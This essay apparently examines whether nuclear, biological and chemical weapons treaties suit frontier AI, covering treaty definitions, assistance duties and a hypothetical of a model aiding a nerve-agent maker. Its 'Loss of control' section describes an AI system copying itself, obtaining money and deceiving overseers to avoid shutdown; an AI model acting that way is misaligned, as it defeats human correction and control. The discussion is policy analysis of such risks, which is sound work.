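# Do the Categories of Weapons-of-Mass-Destruction Treaties Fit Frontier AI?

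## What do the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties do?

Three treaties contain most of the international law on weapons of mass destruction (WMD). The term covers nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and a 1948 United Nations definition also includes future weapons of comparable destructive effect. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 limits which states may have nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 ban biological and chemical weapons for every state that joins. Each treaty has about 190 parties.

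Officials, company heads and scholars have proposed agreements on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that borrow from these treaties. OpenAI's founders wrote in 2023 that the most powerful AI would probably need something like the nuclear inspectorate. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five security arrangements, including the nuclear, biological and chemical ones, for lessons that an AI agreement could use.

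Critics answer that AI is unsuited to such a treaty. Even Carl Robichaud, a nuclear risk specialist who sees lessons for AI in the nuclear record, wrote in Asterisk magazine in 2023 that the analogy can break down quickly. Inspectors can monitor reactors because people broadly agree on what safe operation looks like and which activities lead toward a bomb, but Robichaud saw no such agreement about AI.

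Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. They can write software, answer medical questions and help plan experiments. A developer trains a model by running huge amounts of data through a network of numbers, on thousands of specialised chips, and adjusting the numbers to improve the outputs. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file, which anyone who has it can copy. Compute is the computing work needed to train or run a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute, but copying its weights takes almost none.

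### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

President John F. Kennedy told reporters in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might be able to field nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to prevent that. According to Robichaud in Asterisk, they worked as tacit partners in the negotiations that began in earnest in Geneva in 1965. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in 1970.

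Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China qualify, and because the date is fixed, no other state ever can. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its arsenal. South Africa dismantled its six warheads before joining as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

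Under Article I of the NPT, the five nuclear-weapon states may not hand nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a non-nuclear-weapon state to make them. Under Article II, the other parties may not receive, make or acquire them, or seek help in making them. Both articles cover "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", so claiming a peaceful purpose is no defence. India described its 1974 test as a "peaceful nuclear explosive", an excuse that a non-nuclear party to the NPT could not have used.

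In the 1960s, engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, and the drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty wrote Article V to allow for this. Non-nuclear parties would get the benefits of such explosions at a low price, with no charge for research and development, but they still could not acquire the devices. Little came of the idea, but the article shows that the ban covers nuclear explosive devices even when their purpose is peaceful. The treaty defines which states may have nuclear weapons but, oddly, never defines the weapons themselves.

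The Non-Proliferation Treaty treats nuclear material differently from explosive devices. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both come from plants that also serve civilian power programmes. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article III checks that right by requiring each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspection that show whether nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. Safeguards apply to all source material (chiefly natural uranium) and special fissionable material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) in all of the state's peaceful nuclear activities. Article III also bars every party from supplying such material, or equipment specially designed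 to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards will cover the material. It does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on their own nuclear industries.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies the safeguards. Governments founded it in 1957, before the treaty, to promote nuclear energy and limit its military use. According to Wasil and colleagues, the agency had 178 member states in 2024 and a 35-seat Board of Governors, with 13 seats reserved for countries with advanced nuclear technology and 22 filled by election for two-year terms. Under a basic safeguards agreement, a state declares its material and facilities, and inspectors check them. A stricter agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors wider access, but only in states that volunteer for it. The agency cannot impose sanctions or authorise force itself, but if the Board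 concludes that a state has broken its obligations, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can do so.

The five nuclear-weapon states made a much vaguer commitment in return. Article VI obliges every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline. The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, reported that the May 2026 conference deadlocked over Iran, much as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had each deadlocked over a single regional issue. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, found the parties still split over all three parts of the bargain: disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

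A party may leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on three months' notice. Article X requires it to tell the other parties and the Security Council which "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, but gives nobody the power to reject the explanation. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons. In November 2026 Iranian members of parliament were debating withdrawal, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan have nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty.

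### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of gas and germ weapons in war, but it left states free to make and store them. For decades afterwards, diplomats who wanted to go further tried to deal with both kinds of weapon together. In 1969, the United Kingdom proposed a draft treaty on biological weapons alone. According to the negotiating history in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, the United States backed it because biological weapons looked like the easier problem. Armies had used chemical weapons in modern war, and many states kept them as a deterrent. Those states would be reluctant to give them up without reliable assurance that others were not building them.

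President Richard Nixon had by then ordered a review of US policy, and in November 1969 he renounced biological warfare unconditionally. The Soviet Union dropped its demand for a joint treaty in March 1971. The negotiators reached agreement within months, partly because they did not insist on a way of checking compliance. The UN General Assembly endorsed the text by 110 votes to 0. France abstained, in part because it thought the international controls inadequate, and China called the convention a "sham". It opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975.

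Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans parties from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining a biological agent or toxin if its type or amount has no peaceful justification, such as medical or protective work. It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. The article does not list specific agents or set numerical limits. A laboratory may hold a small sample of a lethal pathogen to develop a vaccine, but holding a tank of the same pathogen with no medical explanation would breach the treaty. The ban depends on intended purpose and not only on an item's name, an approach lawyers call the general purpose criterion.

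Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not list "use", which the Geneva Protocol already covered, or "research" among the activities it bans. The line between permitted research and forbidden development therefore depends on the work's purpose, which an outsider can seldom determine from the equipment.

The convention gave parties nine months from its entry into force to destroy their stocks or divert them to peaceful purposes. Parties may not transfer weapons or help any state, group of states or international organisation to make them. Article IV requires each government to prohibit and prevent the same activities on its own territory, which extends the convention to private laboratories and companies. In Article X, parties promise to exchange equipment and knowledge for peaceful biology, in wording close to that of the NPT.

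The Biological Weapons Convention has no agency to verify compliance. A party that suspects another may consult it, or may complain to the Security Council under Article VI, with whatever evidence it has. The Council may then investigate, though any of its five permanent members can veto an investigation. Since the late 1980s the parties have exchanged data each year to build confidence. In 1994 they set up a group to draft a legally binding instrument that would strengthen the convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed verification method because it was concerned about proprietary information. They also consider the lack of inspections the convention's main weakness, since the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme that only defectors revealed.

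UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* counts 189 parties to the treaty, so membership is not the problem. It also credits the treaty with establishing a strong norm against biological weapons. That is an achievement for a text of 15 articles, though nobody can measure how much of it is due to the treaty and how much to the weapons' limited military appeal.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The BWC committed its parties to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. They finished the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in 1993, and it took effect in April 1997. It is far longer and more demanding than the BWC. Article I, reprinted in *CWC Text Excerpts* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, forbids parties to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons, to make military preparations to use them, or to help anyone else do what the convention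 forbids. It also requires them to destroy the chemical weapons they own, any they abandoned on another party's territory, and the plants that made their weapons.

Article II defines a toxic chemical broadly, as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Chlorine qualifies, as do many medicines at a high enough dose. Toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them) count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception applies only as long as the types and quantities match the stated purpose. The permitted purposes, listed on the website of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military purposes that do not depend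 on toxicity as a method of warfare; and law enforcement, including riot control.

This is the same purpose test as in the BWC. The CWC adds lists to it. Three schedules name the chemicals and precursors that inspectors watch, and the guidelines in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Chemicals* weigh danger against commercial importance:

- Schedule 1 is for chemicals with a history as weapons or a high potential to become them, and with little or no legitimate use. Sarin and mustard gas belong here.
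- Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas that also goes into inks, is an example.
- Schedule 3 is for chemicals that pose a risk but that industry may produce in bulk, such as phosgene, a gas weapon of the First World War and now a raw material for plastics.

The schedules govern verification and do not limit the scope of the ban. A state that invents a new nerve agent for use as a weapon breaches the convention from the start, even if no schedule lists it. This is probably the cleverest feature of the three treaties, because the open-ended definition keeps the ban from going out of date while the lists show inspectors and factory managers where to look. Numerical thresholds serve the same practical purpose. For example, a plant with the capacity to make less than one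 tonne a year of a weapons chemical falls outside the definition of a chemical weapons production facility.

Within 30 days of joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state must declare whether it has chemical weapons, exactly where they are and in what quantity, which production plants it has had since 1946, and how it plans to destroy the weapons and plants. Inspectors then get access to the storage sites, and the state may move the weapons only to a destruction plant. The state pays for the destruction and, normally, for the verification.

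The OPCW, based in The Hague, runs this system. Its designers modelled it on the IAEA, and Wasil and colleagues describe a similar structure, in which a conference of all the parties elects a 41-member Executive Council and a Director-General manages the staff. Reporting requirements, routine inspections of declared sites and challenge inspections at short notice also apply to civilian chemical companies around the world, according to the treaty summary at PacLII, a database of Pacific legal texts.

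The Chemical Weapons Convention has achieved its goal of eliminating declared stockpiles. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, and the last of it, in a rocket filled with sarin, was destroyed at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline. However, Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in Syria that the former government had never disclosed. Four states also remain outside the convention. According to Chemistry World, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

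### Three different designs

The treaties differ in what they prohibit as well as in how many inspectors they have. The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons, forbids them to every other party whatever the purpose, and polices the material those parties could use to make them. The BWC and CWC ban biological and chemical weapons for all parties but let them hold dangerous substances for permitted purposes, so compliance depends mainly on why a party holds them. The CWC funds an inspectorate to check this, while the BWC largely relies on governments' own assurances.

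"The WMD model" for AI therefore has no single meaning. A copy of the NPT would probably let a few leading states keep their frontier models while inspectors tracked chips or some other input everywhere else. Under a treaty like the BWC, every state could build such models but would promise not to use them for certain purposes. A version of the CWC would add registers, declarations and visits to companies. Someone could reasonably favour one of these and oppose the other two, and an objection to one may not apply to another. For example, the complaint that a treaty would freeze the advantage of today's leaders is strong against a copy of the NPT but much weaker against a ban that applies to all parties alike.

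| | NPT | BWC | CWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it bans | The spread of nuclear explosive devices beyond five states | Biological agents and toxins without a peaceful justification, and the means to deliver them | Toxic chemicals meant for prohibited purposes, with their munitions and equipment, and any use of them |
| Whom it binds | All parties, with lighter duties for the five nuclear-weapon states | All parties alike | All parties alike |
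| How it handles dual use | A right to peaceful nuclear energy, with safeguards on the material | A test of purpose, applied to type and quantity | The same test, plus three schedules that direct inspection |
| Who verifies | The IAEA, in non-nuclear-weapon states | No standing body; the Security Council may investigate complaints | The OPCW |
| How a party leaves | Three months' notice, with reasons | Three months' notice, with reasons | 90 days' notice, with reasons |

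The treaties' exit clauses are nearly identical. The CWC's clause, given in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XVI Duration and Withdrawal*, repeats the NPT's language about extraordinary events and supreme interests almost word for word. A state can therefore choose to leave even the CWC, the most intrusive of the three treaties.

Seven features determine whether any of these designs suits frontier AI. A treaty needs an object that its parties can define and a rule for dual-use items, which have both peaceful and hostile uses. It also needs a threshold, a measurable quantity or capability above which duties begin, and some form of verification. The NPT also depends on control of inputs, because its inspectors mainly account for uranium and plutonium, which are scarce. All three treaties bind states and reach private industry only through national law, which matters a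 great deal for frontier AI because companies build it. Each treaty also rests on a political bargain that gave governments a reason to sign.

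## Is a frontier AI model a weapon of mass destruction in law?

A frontier AI model is almost certainly not a weapon of mass destruction under any of the main legal definitions. But people who compare AI with these weapons may mean any of three things: that an AI model is itself a weapon, that it helps people make weapons, or that AI could by itself cause harm on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction, whether or not anyone intended it. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the other two.

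The claim that AI helps people make weapons has the most direct evidence. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of the organisation's scientific advisers, describes a study in which researchers adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model to look for poisons. The model generated tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, some related to known chemical warfare agents. In biology, an October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cited a study in which language models outperformed 94% of the experts tested at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures, but it called the evidence on biological weapons limited and contested.

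### The 1948 definition

In 1948, the UN Commission for Conventional Armaments defined weapons of mass destruction to settle which weapons lay outside its remit. The definition, reproduced in UNODA's *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), lists atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. It also covers future weapons "comparable in destructive effect" to an atomic bomb or any other weapon listed.

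Only this last clause could cover a frontier model, and only if the model is a weapon with a comparable destructive effect. The comparison extends to chemical weapons, and a chemical attack may kill hundreds of people rather than a whole city, so the condition about effect is less demanding than it looks. A very capable model might one day meet that condition.

The harder condition to meet is that the thing must be a weapon, which ordinarily means something people design or use to cause harm. A company that trains a model to write software and answer medical questions has not designed a weapon. If a terrorist then uses the model to learn how to grow a pathogen, it is the pathogen that directly harms people.

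The clause might cover a future AI system built as a weapon without covering frontier models in general. If a government trained a model to shut down power grids and water supplies, and its attacks could kill as many people as nerve gas, the model would be a new weapon. Lawyers could still argue about whether such indirect deaths count as "destructive effect".

The commission also received a wider proposal. According to TIME's *Armaments*, the US adviser Franklin A. Lindsay suggested covering any "instrument or invention" that could do as much damage to life and property as a plague, flood, famine or earthquake. That wording does not require a weapon, so it would cover a civilian AI system with such a capability. It would also cover a large dam, which is a fair reason to prefer the narrower version.

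The 1948 definition bans nothing by itself, but it matters where a treaty uses "weapons of mass destruction" without defining the phrase. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does this when it forbids states to place such weapons in orbit. If frontier models counted as weapons of mass destruction, that rule would apply to the orbital data centres that some technology companies have proposed.

### The three treaties

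The NPT does not define "nuclear weapon." This gap has caused little trouble, because a "nuclear explosive device" must at least be able to produce a nuclear explosion, which a file of model weights cannot do. The drafters could also rely on a visible event, since Article IX classifies states by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967.

An AI treaty would have to define its central term more carefully, because negotiators would need to decide how much capability is too much. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the strategic value of nuclear weapons is binary, in that a state either has them or does not, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

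Article I of the BWC has two parts, which UNODA quotes in full. The first covers biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". A virus with no peaceful justification is therefore illegal whether it is natural or designed with AI, but an AI model used to design one is neither an agent nor a toxin.

The other part covers "weapons, equipment or means of delivery designed to use such agents" for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. A frontier model might count as equipment, but its developer did not design it to use pathogens. Even a specialised model trained to invent pathogens would not fit the wording well, because it would design agents rather than use them. The wording better suits a program that steers a drone while it sprays anthrax.

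Article II of the CWC defines chemical weapons in three parts, any one of which is enough:

- toxic chemicals and their precursors, subject to the purpose test;
- munitions and devices "specifically designed" to cause death or other harm by releasing those chemicals;
- equipment "specifically designed" for use directly in connection with such munitions and devices.

A model is not a chemical, so it could qualify as a chemical weapon only as a device or as equipment. The words "specifically designed" exclude nearly everything with a general use. Without them, an ordinary lorry that once carried gas shells might count as a chemical weapon. They exclude a frontier model for the same reason. However, if an army further trained a copy of the model to aim chemical munitions, that copy could qualify while the original did not, even though the two files might be almost identical.

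Automated laboratories are a harder case because they do much more of the work of designing and making a molecule than a chatbot does. The OPCW group reports that AI planning tools, combined with laboratories that customers operate remotely, could in principle let someone design and make a complex molecule without touching the ingredients. Under Article II, such an installation would still be at most a chemical weapons production facility, a category separate from chemical weapons. The exemption for plants that can make less than one tonne a year would probably cover most laboratories.

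### American criminal law

The federal offence is in section 2332a of title 18 of the U.S. Code's *Use of weapons of mass destruction* (2020). It covers four kinds of weapon:

- destructive devices;
- weapons designed or intended to kill or seriously injure people with toxic chemicals;
- weapons involving a biological agent, a toxin or a vector (something that carries a disease);
- weapons designed to release dangerous radiation.

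A weapon can fall under the statute without being capable of mass destruction. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Q&A on the News* explained that destructive devices include bombs and grenades, and prosecutors charged Dzhokhar Tsarnaev under this law for the Boston Marathon bombing. The statute therefore treats a grenade as a weapon of mass destruction but not a frontier model, however much damage the model could do.

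The offence applies to "a person who" uses such a weapon, or threatens, attempts or conspires to use one. Someone who planned a nerve agent attack with a model's help could face life in prison for the attempt, but the weapon in the indictment would be the nerve agent.

Another American definition, *50 USC 2302*, comes a little closer to covering AI. It includes any "weapon or device" that is intended to kill or seriously injure a significant number of people, or has the capability to do so. The capability test would support including AI, because it makes the developer's purpose irrelevant. But the harm must still come through toxic chemicals, a disease organism or radiation, and a model releases none of these.

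| Definition | AI is a weapon | AI helps make weapons | AI causes mass harm by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 UN formula | Not met by a general model; arguable for a system built to kill on that scale | Met by the resulting weapon, not by the model | Not met unless the system is also a weapon |
| NPT (no definition of the weapon) | Not met | Met by the bomb, not by the model | Not met |
| BWC Article I | Met only by AI designed to deliver agents or toxins | Met by the agent or toxin, not by the model | Not met |
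| CWC Article II | Met only by AI specifically designed for chemical munitions or devices | Met by the chemical, not by the model | Not met |
| 18 U.S.C. 2332a | Met only by AI built into one of the four kinds of weapon | Met by the weapon; the user may be guilty of an attempt | Not met |

The middle column does not mean that helping is lawful, since the treaties also contain duties not to assist weapon-making.

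### Weapons that AI controls

Drone swarms, in which many armed drones coordinate their movements with little human direction, are the closest AI comes to being a weapon in the ordinary sense. The law on these systems is unsettled. Lena Trabucco, a researcher on military law writing for the Hoover Institution, notes that states have no universally accepted definition of an autonomous weapon. She describes AI as a suite of dual-use technologies rather than a single weapon that a treaty could identify and ban.

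The American criminal statute already covers a drone carrying a grenade, but because of the grenade, not the AI. Whether the 1948 clause covers a drone swarm is less clear. A large enough swarm could kill as many people as a chemical attack, but a high death toll alone may not be enough to qualify. American bombers killed roughly 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945, and three years later the commission still left conventional bombing off its list.

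These weapons also seldom need a frontier model. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on hardware roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as a leading Nvidia chip. A treaty on frontier models would not cover such systems.

Gupta and Reddie instead count AI as weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to cause harm, or if it has the "objective immediate capability" to do so. They include systems that materially help an attacker, so a model that can design a new pathogen would qualify whatever its developer intended. They base this definition on the law of armed conflict, which requires governments to review new means and methods of warfare and focuses more on effects than on physical form. They exclude systems that would first need substantial retraining, such as a crop-monitoring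 model that might one day identify military targets.

This is a sensible account of how ordinary software becomes a weapon when an army uses it, but it would work less well as a treaty definition. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair has much the same capability as one that finds them for an attacker, so both would count as weaponised. The definition also covers propaganda and psychological harm, which are far from mass destruction.

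### Lewis's case for amending existing agreements

James Lewis, of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), opposes a separate category for AI. Calls for an international agreement had grown after US researchers used AI to design viruses that attack bacteria, and Lewis responded that "AI is not a weapon." AI can improve existing weapons and may help create new ones, but he thinks governments can best deal with that by amending existing non-proliferation agreements, and that they may never need one specifically for AI.

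Lewis describes two forms an agreement could take. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia could promise not to use AI in research on advanced biological weapons, or negotiators could set specific performance thresholds, as an existing arrangement on missile exports does for range and payload. He considers both premature, partly because the political conditions are missing.

Lewis also argues that AI does not remove the main obstacle to biological warfare. He says biological weapons are easy to make but hard to deploy, and may infect the attacker. He overstates the record when he claims that nobody has used one except in a salad bar and a subway car. Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. His argument is also incomplete, because if unpredictability deters attackers, a design tool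 that made pathogens more predictable would weaken that deterrent.

Lewis is right on the legal point, and the treaty texts support him more strongly than he suggests. Article I of the BWC already covers an AI-designed pathogen, so its definition of a biological weapon hardly needs amending. The convention's real weakness is its lack of inspectors. The OPCW group likewise treats AI as an issue of how to implement the CWC, and its recommendations concern monitoring, outreach, verification, staff readiness and training.

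### Loss of control

Lewis's argument covers AI as an aid to weapon-makers, but not loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. Developers train a model on examples and rewards rather than writing its aims directly, so it may learn to pursue something other than what they wanted. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but a system that could copy itself to other computers, obtain money and deceive its overseers might be very hard to shut down. People who worry about this think such a system could kill on the scale of a war or a pandemic, perhaps while pursuing an aim unrelated to killing. No such disaster has happened, and experts disagree widely about how likely one is.

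If a developer did lose control of an AI system, there might be no hostile user, and the definitions of weapons mostly assume one. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, describes a biological weapon as a pathogen or toxin that is "deliberately released". A company that lost control of a system it had built for medical research would pass the purpose tests in the BWC and CWC. Even if the system itself made a pathogen, it would be hard to name a state that had developed or kept the pathogen, and the American statute applies only to persons. Amending these texts to mention AI would not help, because they would still be rules against hostile purposes.

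Some recent proposals therefore list the danger separately. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for the United States, would have federal agencies grade models on a hazard scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, compare AI with infectious diseases as well as with nuclear weapons. The comparison with disease is apt because an epidemic can start without an attacker.

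Nuclear law also treats accidents separately from weapons. After the Chernobyl reactor accident spread radiation across Europe in 1986, governments wrote new conventions on reporting accidents and, in 1994, on the safety of power plants, rather than extending the NPT.

Someone who agrees with Lewis could reply that loss of control is therefore a matter for safety regulation, not an arms treaty. AI Frontiers takes a similar view of AI governance in general, and recommends following the example of bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Whether this approach would be adequate depends on how bad the first accident could be. Aviation rules improved because investigators could study one crash and prevent the next, but learning from accidents is little help if the first failure kills millions of people.

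## What do the treaties already require when AI helps make a banned weapon?

A government can breach a treaty by helping another to make a banned weapon. The NPT, the BWC and the CWC all forbid parties to assist, encourage or induce others "in any way" to make the weapons they cover. The drafters probably had scientists, blueprints and equipment in mind, but the wording doesn't limit assistance to these. A government that lent another state an AI model to develop nerve gas would breach the CWC, just as if it had lent a team of chemists, whether or not the model itself counts as a weapon in law.

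### Who may not help whom

The clauses differ in who is barred from helping and whom they must not help. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution adds a fourth rule.

| Rule | Who must not assist | Whom they must not assist |
|---|---|---|
| NPT, Article I | The five nuclear-weapon states | Any non-nuclear-weapon state |
| BWC, Article III | Every party | Any state, group of states or international organisation |
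| CWC, Article I | Every party | Anyone |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | Every UN member | Any non-state actor |

The NPT has the narrowest clause. It bans handing over finished weapons to anyone, but it bans assistance only to non-nuclear-weapon states. The ban on assistance therefore does not cover advice to a terrorist group on how to design a bomb. It also does not cover help from one non-nuclear party to another, although the party that received the help would breach Article II. These gaps made some sense in the 1960s, when few people thought that anyone but a government could build a bomb.

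Article III of the BWC has a similar split, since it bans transfers to any recipient but assistance only to some. The parties have agreed at review conferences that the article covers recipients at every level, including those below the state. That reading fits the ban on transfers better than the ban on assistance, but a model that answers questions does not transfer an agent, toxin or equipment.

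The CWC closes this gap by forbidding parties to assist "anyone" in any activity that the convention bans. A government that knowingly gave a private group access to a model for weapons work would clearly breach the CWC if the group wanted a nerve agent. But lawyers could argue about whether it had breached the BWC if the group wanted a pathogen, and most of the current worry about AI is about pathogens.

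### Duties to prohibit and prevent at home

Because only states can breach these treaties, two articles require governments to pass the rules on to people and companies.

The duty to "prohibit and prevent" in Article IV of the BWC applies anywhere under a party's jurisdiction or control, and each party decides what measures are necessary. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) list legislation, regulations and codes of conduct among these measures in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They add that governments often apply the measures by overseeing laboratories that handle dangerous agents. Article IV does not mention assistance.

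Article VII of the CWC is more exact. Each party must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids states to do, back the ban with criminal penalties, and extend those penalties to its own citizens abroad. The convention forbids states to help anyone make chemical weapons, so each party must make such help a crime for companies too. This requirement is the most direct link between any of the three treaties and an AI developer.

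In the United States, for example, section 229 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly assist any person, in any way, to make or use a chemical weapon. Section 175, on biological weapons, covers anyone who knowingly assists a foreign state or an organisation. Both offences require knowledge, which matters a great deal for a company with millions of users because it may not know what each of them is doing.

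The NPT has no equivalent article, so it does not tell its parties to make private bomb-building a crime.

### Resolution 1540

The Security Council filled most of these gaps with Resolution 1540 in April 2004, soon after investigators exposed the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan's private network, which had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The Council adopted the resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds every UN member, including states that never joined the treaties.

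The resolution contains three main duties:

- States must refrain from "any form of support" to non-state actors that try to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
- States must adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to do these things, or to act as accomplices, assist or finance them.
- States must control related materials, through accounting, physical protection, border checks and export controls.

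A non-state actor is any person or body acting without a state's lawful authority in these matters, including companies and lone individuals as well as terrorist groups. A government would clearly breach its duty not to support such actors if it supplied them with a model for weapons work. The duty to control related materials less clearly covers AI, because it includes "technology" only if a treaty, an export-control arrangement or a national list already covers it. A general-purpose model would normally fall outside this duty unless someone listed it.

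Enforcement relies heavily on governments reporting on themselves to a Security Council committee. According to Smith and colleagues, 185 of the 193 UN members have filed the required first report, but only 124 have added information since, and 38 have submitted a plan of action. Reporting under the BWC is no better. Only 60 of its 189 parties submitted the annual confidence-building data every year from 2020, and by mid-2025, 35 had never submitted any. Smith and colleagues attribute the gaps mostly to shortages of staff and continuity, and less to political resistance. A ministry that cannot compile a list of its own laboratories will also struggle to find out how people in its territory are using a foreign AI model.

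### Who is responsible when a model helps a private group?

Suppose a company releases a general-purpose model, and a private group in another country uses it to solve a problem that its members had failed to solve for months. The group then makes a nerve agent. Both countries belong to all three treaties, and the company has never heard of the group.

The group's members have committed serious crimes under their own country's law, but they have not breached the CWC, because they are not parties to it.

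The company has probably committed no crime. Under the American statute, prosecutors would have to show that it knowingly assisted the group, and releasing a product to the public does not show that. That would change if its staff read the group's messages, understood them and left the account open. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but not ordinary carelessness. A company that had published the model's weights would never see the messages, since the group could run its own copy. Victims might still sue for negligence under private law, which is separate from the weapons treaties.

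The company's government has probably not breached the CWC either. Under the general rules of state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a private company's conduct counts as the state's only in limited cases, such as when the state directs or controls that conduct. Research grants and tax breaks would not normally meet that test. Article VII requires the government to have the right criminal law and to apply it, and the government can meet this duty even though the attack took place. The case against the government would be stronger if its experts had tested the model before release, found that it gave this kind of help, and approved it anyway.

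The group's government bears more responsibility, because the production took place on its territory. It would be in breach if it had never criminalized private chemical weapons, or if its police had known about the workshop and done nothing. The group's success alone would not put the government in breach.

If the weapon were a pathogen, the BWC's duty to "prevent" would apply, which is stronger than a duty to prohibit. It would still fall mainly on the group's government, since Article IV concerns weapons work on a state's own territory or under its control. Lawyers would probably interpret it as a duty to use all means reasonably available rather than to guarantee success, much as the International Court of Justice interpreted the duty to prevent genocide in 2007. If the company's government had knowingly helped the group, Resolution 1540 would cover the help whether or not Article III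 did. For a nuclear device, Resolution 1540 would again be the main rule, because the NPT's assistance clause does not mention private groups.

So the most likely outcome is that only the group has broken the law. A weapon made with a model's help could kill thousands of people even though two governments and a company had all met their obligations. The existing rules deal well with governments and companies that help deliberately, but badly with those that help by accident.

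A milder version of this case has already occurred. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of its Claude models that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the report's biology chapter describes five cases of researchers who used Claude for advanced work that could also serve a weapons programme. Anthropic banned the accounts and says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. None of the cases involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. No article of the three treaties required Anthropic to look for such users or report them. But if its staff had found them and left the accounts open, the company could no longer have claimed not to know about them.

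### How much do the models help?

The law sets no minimum for assistance. Help that shortened a weapons project by a week could count as assisting "in any way", provided the helper knew about the project. The amount of help does matter for a government's duty to prevent, because what a government can reasonably do depends on what it can foresee. Researchers measure the amount of help as uplift, the extra ability a model gives someone compared with other sources, such as an internet search.

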